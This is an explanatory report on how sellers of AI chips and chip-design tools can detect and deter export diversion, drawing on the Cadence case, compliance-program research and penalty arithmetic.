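To test a boxed server, someone has to unpack it and supply about 10 kilowatts of power, which an ordinary warehouse may not be able to provide. The inspector can have the selected machines taken to a test rack and watch them the whole way. If each test takes an hour, two engineers working together can finish 22 in about three days.

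If a buyer has thousands of servers still in boxes and nowhere to run even a few of them, the seller has good reason to hold the next shipment. A construction delay could be the cause, but the seller can check that with the landlord or the electricity company instead of accepting the buyer's lease as proof.

### Location reports from the machines

Inspection visits are far apart, so some interest has moved to software that reports a chip's location, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced monitoring software of this kind in December 2025, describing it as an optional service that customers install themselves.

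A server in a known place can help estimate a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing how long the signed answer takes to return. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometers from Shenzhen. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip takes at least about 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through ordinary optical fiber. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen.

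A slow response is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method is also too coarse to distinguish a declared site in Johor from a warehouse across town. But it is well suited to checking whether the machines have left for China, which matters most for the Malaysian order.

The main weakness of an optional service is that a smuggler has no reason to install it. A seller can get around this by making reports a condition of sale, so that a machine that fails to report also attracts attention. Many machines will fail to report for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a site with no internet connection. If 2% of 8,300 honestly used servers are offline on a given day, 166 will fail to report. The seller can't investigate all of them daily, but it can look for a large group that stopped reporting in the same week and send an inspector.

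Checking repair requests takes less work than inspecting sites and can help reveal diversion. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company provides no service or support for illegally diverted systems. Thousands of working servers normally produce a steady number of faults, so a large customer that never asks for help is worth visiting, although it may simply have good engineers who handle repairs themselves.

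### Cost, privacy and security

Cost is the weakest objection to inspecting AI servers, since even a $60,000 visit by an outside testing team would add only 0.1% to the cost of the Johor order. Inspections cost more for a seller with hundreds of small customers in different countries, but the seller can focus them on new cloud companies and very large buyers. Lost business may cost more than the inspections, since a buyer who dislikes them can go to a competitor that doesn't ask for them.

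Checking goods after delivery can expose clients' private information, a risk that deserves more attention. A data center often holds machines that several clients rent, so an inspector may see equipment that belongs to companies with no part in the sale. Monitoring software can also reveal how busy a client's machines are, which a competitor would like to know. The seller can limit these risks by collecting only the chip's identity and approximate location and keeping those records away from its sales staff.

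The security argument is strongest against devices that could shut down a chip remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches and backdoors would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack important systems. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Foreign buyers who believe such suspicions may choose other suppliers.

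Reading a chip's identity during a visit is much less dangerous, because the inspector sends one request with the buyer's knowledge and can't control the machine. Regular location reports fall between the two. They need software and a network connection, both of which attackers could exploit even if the software can't disable anything. A military contractor or a bank could reasonably refuse them and offer more frequent inspections instead.

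Some members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. As introduced, the bill would have required controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location within six months of enactment. Sellers would also have had to tell BIS about credible information that a chip had gone to an unauthorized place or user, or had been tampered with.

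Congress did not pass the bill in 2025, and any version not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The strongest case for legislation is that if every seller has to demand location reports, a buyer can't avoid them by switching suppliers. Sellers would still have to decide what to do when a report looks wrong. Until a law passes, a seller that wants the right to turn on location reporting on a customer's servers has to negotiate it before the sale, while the customer still needs something from the seller.

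## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the sale

A failed inspection changes nothing unless someone who can hold the next order hears about it. Compliance staff use the term escalation for when an employee reports doubts about a customer to someone with the power to stop sales, who then decides whether the order goes ahead.

In the Johor example, the field engineer who finds half the racks empty probably reports to a service manager, who may answer to the head of sales for Asia. If four people, including the engineer, must pass the report on and each does so 80% of the time, it reaches the compliance team in only 41% of cases. If the engineer can write to the team directly, it arrives in 80% of cases. Long chains may do even worse with bad news, because a manager who wants the sale has a reason to withhold it.

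A direct reporting line to someone who can only give advice isn't enough. It is safer if a credible report automatically freezes the account, before anyone has decided whether the report is right. Someone outside the sales department then investigates and records why the order was released or refused. Even this fails if employees don't recognize an export problem when they see one, or if the investigator accepts the customer's explanation without checking it.

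### Cadence and the defense university

Cadence, a Californian company that sells chip-design software and hardware, had a prompt and accurate warning. On February 18, 2015, BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List. China's Central Military Commission leads the university, which had used American components in its TianHe supercomputers. The US government believed these supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

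The same day, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues at the parent company and its Shanghai subsidiary to say the listing meant "that export licenses will be required if sales are made". The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025) quotes the email in a statement of facts that Cadence admitted was true.

The sales continued for more than five years. Cadence's customer database listed the university under an alias, "Central South CAD Center" (CSCC), to which the Shanghai subsidiary had been selling since 2002. The database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. That address doesn't exist, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* of July 2025, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus.

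Several employees in China knew who the customer was, and some of them hid it. In May 2015, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, the account's salesperson told a professor at the university that future projects could keep using the CSCC name or any other. In October 2019, a sales director had a weekly email recalled and resent without its reference to the People's Liberation Army.

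Other employees encountered the facts while doing their jobs. Technicians installed and repaired Cadence hardware on the campus, and one of them described the site as a "military based campus". Sales staff emailed software license keys to university addresses.

In mid-2020, BIS tightened its rules on military customers, and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed the firm's Chinese accounts in response. They found no public record that CSCC existed. Cadence's own files showed that CSCC's contacts used university email addresses and that the hardware was on the university's campus. Cadence ended the relationship on about September 10, 2020.

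*Cadence Pays $140M on China Exports*, a commentary on the compliance blog Radical Compliance, says the case began with a government subpoena in 2020. The statement of facts dates that subpoena to February 2021, so Cadence's own review found the problem before investigators asked about it. The review is good evidence that an ordinary search of company records can expose a front company, and it is also evidence that Cadence could have run the same search years earlier.

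### What managers outside China had seen

The plea agreement accurately describes employees in China who kept the truth from colleagues, including compliance staff, but BIS's order shows that managers and finance staff elsewhere also had information that should have made them ask more questions.

In August 2016, a vice president in charge of the Asia Pacific region emailed a more senior executive to complain that Cadence was losing business because it had stopped shipping new hardware to CSCC over a late payment. The email described CSCC as a chip designer for the TianHe supercomputer. BIS had named TianHe in its reasons for listing the university, so a compliance officer who saw the email could have quickly connected CSCC to the university. Instead, the company dealt with the debt. Cadence China then sold CSCC more than $43 million of products, about 95% of the total in the case.

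Cadence could evidently hold an order when a customer didn't pay. Its credit staff had reason to look at CSCC and make a decision each time, but they were assessing whether CSCC would pay. In April 2020, a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. CSCC wasn't in the commercial credit databases, and Cadence had never seen its accounts. A vice president in finance suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

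Finance staff may not have known that failing to confirm a customer's existence was an export red flag. A company can fix this by requiring its credit team to tell compliance, before the next shipment, about any customer whose existence it can't confirm. This rule would flag some small private firms that publish nothing, but few that spend millions of dollars on chip-design tools.

Cadence's compliance staff checked CSCC at least once, in January 2019, when Cadence asked it for a letter confirming that the deals involved no prohibited user. Such a letter is useful evidence if the customer is later caught lying, but it is almost useless for detecting the lie. Until the end of 2019, Cadence had one export control officer responsible for its compliance program, which probably limited how much anyone could verify.

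### Moving the contracts to Phytium

Cadence's compliance staff had found the problem by September 2020, but the company mishandled it. In early October, the head of CSCC complained to a Cadence executive about the suspension and wrote that CSCC "is effectively Feiteng", the Chinese name of the chip designer Phytium. The message circulated among Cadence's senior executives in both languages. In November and December, Cadence agreed to let CSCC assign its contracts to Phytium.

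Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity not then on the Entity List, and obtained addresses that it could verify were not the university's. Phytium also signed a certificate saying that its products had no military use and that nobody from a listed organization would use Cadence's tools.

These checks could not establish that the transfer was lawful, because a company may not deal in items it knows were exported unlawfully, whoever the new user is. The tools had already gone to a listed university without a license, so the transfer would have been unlawful even if Phytium had no connection to the university.

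The two customers were also closely connected. An engineering director described moving contacts in Cadence's system from CSCC to Phytium. An employee preparing an inventory audit wrote that the two companies were "the same customer" under different names and sent both sets of audit papers to one person in a single email.

One employee's doubt did reach someone senior enough to object, but the transfers went ahead. In November 2020, an operations analyst asked for legal guidance about hardware on loan to CSCC, because the loan was about to expire. A vice president replied that the first priority was to keep the customer happy. A colleague forwarded the exchange to Cadence's deputy general counsel, who asked whether trouble over the loan could affect revenue from a new hardware deal, and added that "we also know they are related with respect to all these transactions". BIS chose which emails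 to quote, and the lawyer may have given better advice elsewhere.

Cadence moved software and design technology to Phytium between about November 11, 2020, and February 1, 2021. It prepared to move the hardware but never did. It put Phytium on hold on March 31, eight days before Phytium's own listing took effect. In its papers, the government attributes that hold to an internal compliance review, but Cadence had received BIS's subpoena the month before, so it is hard to say what Cadence would have done without the subpoena.

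To close the account properly, Cadence would have had to stop support, cut off access to the software and refuse the assignment. The loaned machines were harder to deal with, because the same prohibition covers removing or transporting an unlawfully exported item. Cadence would have had to ask BIS what it could do with them, which would have meant telling BIS how they got there.

### How many exports, and how large a penalty?

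Official documents give three different counts:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 56 | Unlawful exports to CSCC between 2015 and 2020: 10 hardware sales, 17 software sales, 7 sales of design technology and 22 hardware loans |
| 61 | BIS's charges: the 56 exports, 2 charges over Phytium and 3 over software downloads by other listed companies |
| 59 | Exports "at least", through September 2020, with no breakdown |

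The correct number of exports to the university is 56. The plea agreement, the BIS order and the Justice Department's *Information*, the document that formally charged Cadence, all use the same breakdown. They value these exports at $45.3 million, including the market value of the loaned hardware. The figure of 59 comes from the Justice Department's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, and the department's web page on the case repeats it. Adding the three download charges to the 56 would give 59, but those charges run to December 2021, so they can't fully explain the difference.

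BIS's civil penalty was $95,312,000, according to its order. The criminal penalty was $117.8 million, made up of a $72.5 million fine and $45.3 million in forfeiture. To avoid charging Cadence twice for part of the total, BIS credited $47.7 million of its penalty against the criminal payment, and the Justice Department credited $24.8 million against the payment to BIS. Cadence reported in the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of its annual report that it paid the remaining $140.6 million in 2025.

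### Holds that find the customer

In 2015, the export control officer emailed salespeople about a legal requirement and relied on them to apply it to their own customer. Nobody put a hold on CSCC's account until September 2020. An automatic hold doesn't depend on salespeople because it freezes an account as soon as BIS lists the customer.

But a hold that matched only customer names would have missed CSCC. Matching addresses would probably have missed it too, because BIS didn't add the Deya Road addresses to the university's entry until June 2019, and Cadence's database had the street wrong. The university's email domain was the better clue. When BIS lists an organization, a seller should search its own contact lists, support tickets, download accounts and customer list for the organization's email domain and known staff. This would produce some false matches, such as a researcher who had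 changed jobs, but one person could check them in a few days.

Radical Compliance suggests going further and scanning or blocking email to listed organizations. That could have stopped the license keys that Cadence's staff sent to university addresses, but not the messages they sent to the same people at Phytium addresses and free email accounts. Employees who knew about the filter could have sent everything to those other addresses.

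A hold also has to cover every way a customer can obtain the product. Cadence had procedures for cutting off newly listed customers, but gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron download software after their listings. A separate control limited the damage, since the three companies never received the keys to unlock most of what they downloaded. For a software company, controlling the keys may be more reliable than trying to close every download page.

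Someone must be able to lift a hold on a shipment, and that person can be wrong or under pressure. Applied Materials manually released its shipments to SMIC based on a mistaken legal theory, and prosecutors allege that Supermicro executives worked to get holds removed. Requiring a second approval from someone outside both sales and the team that wrote the release criteria would make either failure less likely.

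### Compliance staff inside the subsidiary

More training would probably not have helped Cadence, because staff already understood the rule well enough to disguise the customer, CSCC. The export control officer had trained the salespeople on that account, including at sessions in China. At least one session covered the Entity List and the instruction to report a customer with direct military ties or an address at a known prohibited site.

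A compliance officer who worked in the Shanghai office and read Chinese would have been harder to deceive. The naming convention used by the head of sales could hide the university only from people who saw just the English name. The officer could also have read the 2017 and 2018 contracts that named the university as a party, or asked a technician where the machines were.

This officer should report to compliance at headquarters, which should also set the officer's pay and decide on any dismissal. If the head of sales in China controls pay and dismissal, the officer is in much the same position as the salespeople. Even an officer who reports to headquarters will eat lunch with the sales team and may come to share its view of an important customer. Headquarters can reduce that risk by moving officers between offices and sending its own auditors to check a sample of accounts.

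A parent company may have to answer for its subsidiary's conduct. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that Cadence, the parent, pleaded guilty, although the detailed allegations mostly concerned its Chinese subsidiary. The plea agreement requires Cadence to make a senior executive responsible for compliance, with enough independence from management and direct access to the board or internal audit. BIS also ordered two internal audits that must cover the oversight of Cadence China.

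The statement of facts calls Cadence's current program effective, and the Justice Department decided an independent monitor was unnecessary. Cadence has hired more compliance staff and screens its databases more thoroughly. But both sides negotiated that description, and the first audit report isn't due until March 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the program would catch another case like CSCC.

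### Reporting channels and rewards

A technician who installs a machine on a military campus needs a way to report it that bypasses the sales team. The plea agreement requires Cadence to have an effective internal reporting system, confidential where possible, and to protect the people who use it. A company should accept reports in the employee's own language and tell the employee what came of them, since people tend to stop reporting if nothing seems to happen.

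A reporting channel only works for employees who think they have something to report. The Cadence technicians discussed the base's strict security rules as a practical problem for their work, and may never have learned that the university was on a US list. A better method is to include a question on every installation form about whether the site belongs to a military or government body. The answer should go to compliance automatically, so the technician doesn't have to accuse anyone.

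Employees can also go to the government, which sometimes pays for information. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network runs the main US program that might apply. Congress extended the program to sanctions violations in December 2022, and it offers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. For a sum like Cadence's $140.6 million, the award would be between $14 million and $42 million.

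The program only partly covers export-control violations, however. Its 2022 extension covers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but according to the plea agreement, that act was the basis for export-control cases only for conduct before August 13, 2018. The Export Control Reform Act governs later conduct. A tip about a recent violation of export controls alone may therefore earn nothing unless it also leads to a sanctions or money-laundering case. In April 2025, senators introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to give BIS its own reward program. Before relying on a reward, an employee should have a lawyer check the current terms.

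Rewards have other limits. An employee can lose a job within a week, while the government may take years to finish a case. Someone living in China who tells a US agency about equipment on a military campus could also face Chinese criminal charges, and no American law can protect them from that.

### What Chinese law may keep from the parent

Chinese law can restrict what a subsidiary sends abroad, including personal information and anything officials regard as a state secret, which could easily cover details of a military customer. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A parent company may therefore see a record but not be free to give it to those agencies, or it may never receive the record.

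Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* (2025), a law firm's note, says US agencies typically react unfavorably when companies report difficulty in providing information held in China. Cadence gave investigators records it had collected outside China, but it received only partial credit for cooperation because it had not taken the initiative to obtain certain employee communications or arrange interviews with certain staff in China. The government's papers don't say whether Chinese law was the reason. Under the plea agreement, Cadence may still withhold material that local law protects, but it must list what it withholds and prove that the restriction is real.

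Cadence's compliance staff already had access to the contact details and installation records that led to the closure of CSCC's account, so secrecy law doesn't explain why Cadence missed CSCC for so long. Before the first sale, a parent company can require that the customer's contacts, installation address and service reports be kept on a system that headquarters can search. If the subsidiary's lawyers say that Chinese law forbids sending even those, the parent can't check who is using its products and shouldn't ship controlled ones to that customer.

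## Whether the firm has reason to look

Cadence had CSCC's university email addresses on file for years, and the chipmakers could have obtained customs data on Russia before BIS gave it to them. Checking this information would have cost little compared with the sales at stake. There are three main explanations for why firms don't look, or look and find nothing, and they call for different remedies.

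### Deception, incentives or enforcement

Sellers usually blame diversion on skilled deception, which a private firm has few legal powers to uncover. Jensen Huang made this argument when he wrote that no company alone can stop smuggling. If he is right, extra compliance spending will achieve little, and governments should do more of the policing. The explanation fits best when the seller's own files held nothing suspicious, when other careful sellers accepted the same buyer, or when the deception also fooled a government inspector. It fits badly when journalists uncovered the deception using public records.

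Another explanation is that the people who make the sale don't bear its risks. Kimberly Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that managers can gain from misconduct and suffer few of the losses. A salesperson on a 1% commission would earn $600,000 from the Johor order. If the servers turn up in Shenzhen three years later, the company pays the fine, and the salesperson may have left. Evidence for this explanation would include warnings that stopped at someone with a sales target, holds lifted at sales managers' request, and bonuses the firm never took back. Failures should also cluster around the accounts that pay the highest commissions.

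Critics such as Senator Blumenthal argue that government enforcement is too weak. On this view, a firm can do well by not looking, even if all its employees are loyal to it. This would be more believable if fines were small compared with profits, if careful firms lost business to careless ones, and if firms tightened their checks only when the government acted. TSMC's new restrictions on Chinese orders fit this pattern, because they followed a BIS rule. Seagate fits it less well, because Western Digital and Toshiba faced the same rule and the same fines, and they stopped selling to Huawei.

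More than one explanation can apply to the same sale. A false story about a Californian parent company is more likely to succeed if the account manager wants the commission and the firm doesn't expect a penalty.

### When a fine is enough

A simple calculation shows how often the government would have to catch violations for fines alone to deter them. Suppose a firm is considering a sale that it knows is unlawful. The sale is worth *V*, the firm's profit margin is *m*, and the government catches the firm with probability *p*. For a large sale, the maximum civil fine is 2*V*, so the expected fine is at most 2*pV*. The profit is *mV*. A fine alone deters the sale only if:

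2*pV* > *mV*, which means *p* > *m*/2

At a 50% margin, the Johor order earns $30 million and risks a fine of $120 million, so the government has to catch more than one such sale in four for the expected fine to exceed the profit. This threshold is the same for a sale of any size, because the profit and the fine are both proportional to the sale's value.

| Profit margin | Detection rate needed |
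|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 37.5% |

The same fine is therefore a much weaker threat to a firm that designs chips or software, where margins are often high, than to one that assembles servers from other firms' parts.

The table assumes the maximum fine, which BIS doesn't always impose. Applied Materials paid the maximum, but Seagate's $300 million fine was about 27% of the value of its sales to Huawei. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit, so the fine alone would have deterred a calculating firm only if it thought its chance of being caught was nearly 50% or higher.

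Delay also weakens fines. Cadence paid in 2025 for exports that began in 2015. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a fine five years away costs a firm only 62% as much as a fine today. At a 50% margin, that delay raises the detection rate needed to deter a violation from 25% to about 40%.

On the other hand, a long scheme is riskier than a single sale. Suppose a firm makes ten equal sales, each with a 5% chance of discovery, and investigators who find one go on to find the rest. The firm then has a 40% chance of paying a fine on all ten.

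The maximum fine is also larger relative to the value of a small sale, because it is never below $374,474. Coastal PVA's 18 alleged sales averaged about $22,000, and the maximum fine for a sale of that size is about 17 times its value. At a 50% margin, a 3% detection rate would be enough to deter such a sale, but only if the firm knew it needed a license.

### When checking pays for itself

Most sellers aren't planning a crime, so the more useful calculation is whether it pays them to check. Suppose 1% of orders like the one from Johor involve diversion, and a thorough check before shipping would expose half of those. The check then has a 0.5% chance of stopping a diverted sale. When it does, the firm avoids the expected fine but loses the profit. The check is worth:

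0.005 × (2*pV* − *mV*)

If the government catches 40% of diverted sales, the expected fine on this order is $48 million and the profit is $30 million. The check is worth $90,000 to the firm, enough to pay for a site visit and several weeks of an analyst's time. At a 20% detection rate, the expected fine falls to $24 million, and even a free check would cost the firm $30,000 on average.

When fines are too weak to deter deliberate violations, they also give an honest firm no financial reason to look for diversion. The problem is worse where liability depends on knowledge, because the government must find the diversion and prove what the firm knew. BIS's rule against self-blinding is meant to stop firms from escaping liability by staying ignorant, but it works only if investigators can show that the firm avoided the facts.

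### What else a firm can lose

Criminal penalties can raise the cost well above the civil maximum. Cadence paid $140.6 million in total, about three times the value of its unlawful exports to the university. Seagate's proposed $175 million settlement with investors would bring its total to $475 million. At that total, the detection rate needed to deter sales like Seagate's falls from nearly 50% to about 32%, or somewhat less.

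Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, but managers can go to prison themselves. Someone who would risk the company's money for a $600,000 commission may not risk 20 years in prison. But prosecutors have to prove willfulness, so the threat is strongest for people who take part in a scheme and weakest for those who don't ask questions.

Losing the right to export could cost a large firm more than any fine. Suppose that loss would cost the seller of the Johor servers $1 billion. If every firm that got caught lost its export rights, a detection rate of 2.7% would deter the sale. If only one in 50 lost them, the detection rate would need to be about 21%. Large firms have some reason to expect leniency, since BIS suspended Applied's three-year ban, and a ban that took effect would hurt the firm's customers and suppliers.

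Damage to a firm's reputation is harder to estimate. A firm can lose government contracts and good employees after a scandal, but a customer that needs a particular chip may have no other supplier.

This arithmetic shows that deterring high-margin sellers requires a substantial chance of catching them, or a credible threat of penalties beyond the fine. It can't prove that enforcement is too weak, because nobody knows the true detection rate. It also leaves out managers who obey the law because they think they should. Krawiec, a critic of compliance programs, believes most managers sincerely want to prevent violations.

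### Programs built to satisfy regulators

Since 1991, US sentencing guidelines have offered lower fines to firms with an "effective" compliance program. Krawiec objects that firms can easily copy the outward signs of such a program, while courts have trouble judging whether it works. A program that exists only on paper can therefore protect a firm from punishment without preventing violations. In the fine calculation, if the government halves the penalty because a firm has a program, the detection rate needed for deterrence doubles, from 25% to 50% at a 50% margin.

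Krawiec found only three large studies that had tested programs like those the guidelines recommend, and none showed that the programs deterred violations. One examined cases that four federal agencies brought against 485 companies between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. Another compared companies' programs with their workplace-safety records, and found that companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeat violations. The researchers suspected that some firms used the programs to hide management's involvement or reduce their liability.

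This evidence is suggestive but weak. Companies in dangerous industries or with past violations may build larger programs because they need them, and official records count only the violations that somebody found. Still, if the programs had prevented many violations, three large studies would probably have shown some sign of it.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts came to accept such programs as proof of good conduct. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated a grievance procedure or an antiharassment policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reports that by 1999 judges did this in more than 35% of trial-court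 opinions.

Under one employer's policy, a woman was supposed to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. A court acknowledged the problem but still counted the policy in the employer's favor.

Krieger and colleagues also measured how this reasoning related to who won. Each procedure that a judge accepted without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything. The drop was about 70% when the judge had examined the procedure and found it adequate, so unexamined procedures helped employers almost as much. The researchers accept that some judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and cited the procedure afterward, but they found the same pattern in cases where that was less likely.

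In Krawiec's reading of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), three things encourage symbolic compliance: unclear law, no good measure of results, and professionals who interpret the law for firms. Export controls have all three. BIS left the meaning of "U.S. origin" open, nobody can calculate a diversion rate, and law firms advise sellers on what a good program contains. The comparison with discrimination law has limits, because BIS has technical staff and can inspect goods, while a judge mostly depends on what the two sides present.

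### Why firms count training sessions

*Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), by Hui Chen and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, argues that firms measure the wrong things. Chen advised Justice Department prosecutors on compliance programs from 2015 to 2017. Companies brought her thick binders of policies but no evidence that they had tested the policies or counted breaches.

Their best example is Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee whom prosecutors charged in 2012 in a case about bribing an official. Peterson had received seven training sessions and 35 reminders on the subject. He later said that an employee could give his name at the start of a training call, quietly hang up and still get credit. The Justice Department chose not to prosecute Morgan Stanley, and many people took that as approval of its compliance program.

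According to a survey that Chen and Soltes cite, firms most often judge training by the share of employees who finish it. That number is easy to collect and looks good to a regulator, whereas a count of violations could look bad and help a prosecutor. In the same survey, only 70% of firms tried to measure whether their programs worked, and only a third of those were confident they had the right measures.

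Other common figures can mislead. A firm that disciplined five employees last year may have punished everyone who broke the rules, or only five of the 50 who did. Chen and Soltes have seen firms punish junior staff while protecting senior executives and high earners.

Their case rests mainly on professional experience and surveys, so it is better at explaining how programs fail than at showing how often they do. NYU's more recent *A Reflection on the OECD's Report (Part I)* (2025) is consistent with their case. It describes companies that judge their anti-corruption programs by how far they reduce the risk of enforcement. A firm with that goal could rationally prefer a well-documented program to one that finds more violations.

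### What newer research adds

Recent reviews are only slightly less pessimistic than Krawiec's. *Compliance Management Systems* (2021) found that firms with certain kinds of program had fewer violations, though the effects were modest. *Preventing corporate crime from within* (2019) was more doubtful, concluding that programs are most likely to work in the firms that need them least, because their leaders already want to comply, outside oversight works and the company has a culture of obeying the law.

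If that is right, comparing firms with and without programs can overstate the programs' effect, since careful firms would have had fewer violations anyway. The finding also suggests that government enforcement and internal compliance strengthen each other. If so, company programs would work worst where a regulator relies on them because it lacks inspectors.

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested one part of these programs by sending four invented concerns about misconduct to the reporting hotlines of nearly 250 firms. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. But more than 90% of firms responded promptly, which counts against the view that most hotlines are only for show.

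Soltes points out that a prompt reply doesn't show that the firm will investigate properly. But the experiment found broken phone lines that a review of written policies would have missed.

None of this research is about export controls. Companies can often find workplace accidents and harassment within their own operations, while diversion may happen in another country after several resales. Export programs might therefore do worse than the studies suggest, although turning away a buyer is easier than changing how thousands of employees behave.

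### Measuring violations that never happened

Defenders of compliance programs can reasonably reply to this research that programs also prevent violations that nobody sees, and that a better program may make the firm's record look worse by finding more problems. A firm can test this defense by creating cases where it already knows the right answer.

One method is to send test orders. Internal auditors set up a fictitious buyer with a website, a plausible business and a few of BIS's red flags, then ask the sales team for servers. Staff pass if they stop the order or send it for investigation. The auditors cancel the order before anyone ships goods or files papers with the government.

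Suppose staff stop 21 of 30 test orders, a catch rate of 70%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 85%. If the firm also refused 14 real buyers that turned out to be diverters, it can estimate that about 20 diverters tried to buy (14 ÷ 0.7) and six succeeded. The number that succeeded would be 14 if the true catch rate were 50%, and two or three if it were 85%.

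These estimates assume that the test orders are about as hard to detect as real smugglers' orders. A skilled smuggler may have a better cover story than the auditors, in which case more than six got through. The firm may also never learn whether a refused buyer was a smuggler. Test orders don't measure how many smugglers stayed away because they knew the firm was strict, some of whom will have gone to its competitors.

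Invented reports and orders also waste staff time. After academics sent hoax claims to company hotlines, a critic complained in Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go off the rails* that a firm might even report a hoax to its regulator by mistake. A firm that runs its own tests can avoid this by giving a sealed list of the tests to one senior lawyer outside the sales department, who can step in before anyone contacts the government.

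The other method is to recheck customers that the program has already cleared. A different investigator should do the recheck without seeing the original analyst's reasons, using evidence that the first check didn't use, such as electricity contracts or a site visit.

Choosing these customers at random from the whole list doesn't work well when diverters are rare. In the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 customers, the checks cleared 9,687, including six diverters. Even if the second investigation never made a mistake, investigating a random sample of 200 cleared customers would have only about a 12% chance of finding a diverter. If it found none, as many as 1.5% of cleared customers, or about 145 companies, could still plausibly be diverters.

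Concentrating on the riskiest group works better here too. In the same example, the checks cleared 187 new cloud companies in countries with a known diversion problem, and three of them were diverters. A random sample of 60 of these companies would have a 69% chance of including at least one diverter. The firm should still recheck a few ordinary customers, because smugglers will learn which group gets the most attention.

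Firms can also use test orders to find out whether a new measure helps. For example, they could introduce new training in half of their sales offices, chosen at random, and then send similar test orders to every office. If the trained offices don't stop more of these orders than the other offices do, the training probably isn't worth keeping, even if every employee completed it.

### Can the head of compliance say no?

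A compliance department may know how to measure its work and still avoid doing so if bad results would upset the people who control its budget. A reviewer should find out who appoints the head of compliance, who sets that person's pay and who can dismiss them. It is safest for independent directors to make all these decisions. The head of sales should have no say in them, and the compliance bonus shouldn't depend on revenue. The same should hold for a compliance officer in a subsidiary.

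Compliance officers often report to the company's top lawyer, which can create a different conflict. In a survey by Corporate Compliance Insights, one respondent in that position said that when legal and compliance disagree, "Legal wins by default." Respondents who reported to the chief executive or the board were more satisfied. But compliance officers like arrangements that give them more status, so their satisfaction is only modest evidence that these arrangements prevent violations.

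A senior title isn't enough either. *To control or to compromise?* found that companies whose compliance chiefs ranked higher were more likely to violate the US law against bribing foreign officials. The paper suggests that promotion can make a compliance chief more willing to compromise with management. But companies that expect trouble may promote their compliance chiefs, so the study doesn't show that higher rank causes violations. The finding is still a good reason to ask about a compliance chief's powers instead of their title.

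Perhaps the most revealing question is whether the head of compliance has ever stopped a large sale. The Justice Department's 2017 questions for prosecutors, which Chen drafted, include whether compliance concerns have led a company to stop or change specific deals. Under later guidance (Department of Justice, 2024), prosecutors still use no fixed formula and consider whether a program worked at the time of the offense.

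A useful account of a stopped order gives the date, the order's value, the reason for stopping it and the names of anyone who objected. It also says whether the order later went ahead under another name or through a reseller. The reviewer should also check what happened to the person who stopped it, since a compliance chief who lost a bonus or left within a few months is a warning to the next one. Refusing a $60 million order in the last week of a quarter is strong evidence of real authority, whereas refusing a $20,000 order from an unknown buyer is weak evidence.

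Some firms won't have an example, perhaps because they make few large sales and all their buyers are well known. In that case, the reviewer can ask for the largest order that compliance delayed, even by a week, and find out who approved its release. If compliance has never delayed a large order either, the board can arrange a large test order and see whether anyone stops it.

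## Telling the government, and the government's own checks

A firm that stops a suspicious order may find that it shipped an earlier one to the same customer. Suppose the Johor buyer took 200 servers last year, and records suggest that they are now in Shenzhen. The seller can stop and disclose the problem, stop and stay silent, or carry on.

Continuing to sell is by far the most dangerous choice, because the seller now knows about the diversion and any further sale could expose its managers to prison. Holding the next shipment isn't enough either. Cadence closed the university's account but then let the university assign its contracts to Phytium, and that assignment added two charges to the case.

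Deciding whether to disclose is harder, because the EAR generally don't require a firm to report its own past violations. One exception covers information the firm has given BIS. If the seller named the Johor site in a license application and later learns that the servers are elsewhere, it must correct the application.

### What a firm gets for disclosing

BIS gives credit for a voluntary disclosure only if it arrives before the government has learned of the problem from someone else and started investigating. The firm can send a short notice first and then has 180 days to send the full account. BIS treats disclosure as a strong mitigating factor, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating one, according to *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, a law firm's analysis of the Cadence settlement by Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues.

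Under guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, disclosure halves the upper limit of the starting fine. For the $60 million Johor order, the limits would be:

| | Firm disclosed | Firm did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Half the value of the sale: $30 million | The value of the sale: $60 million |
| Egregious case | Half the statutory maximum: $60 million | The statutory maximum: $120 million |

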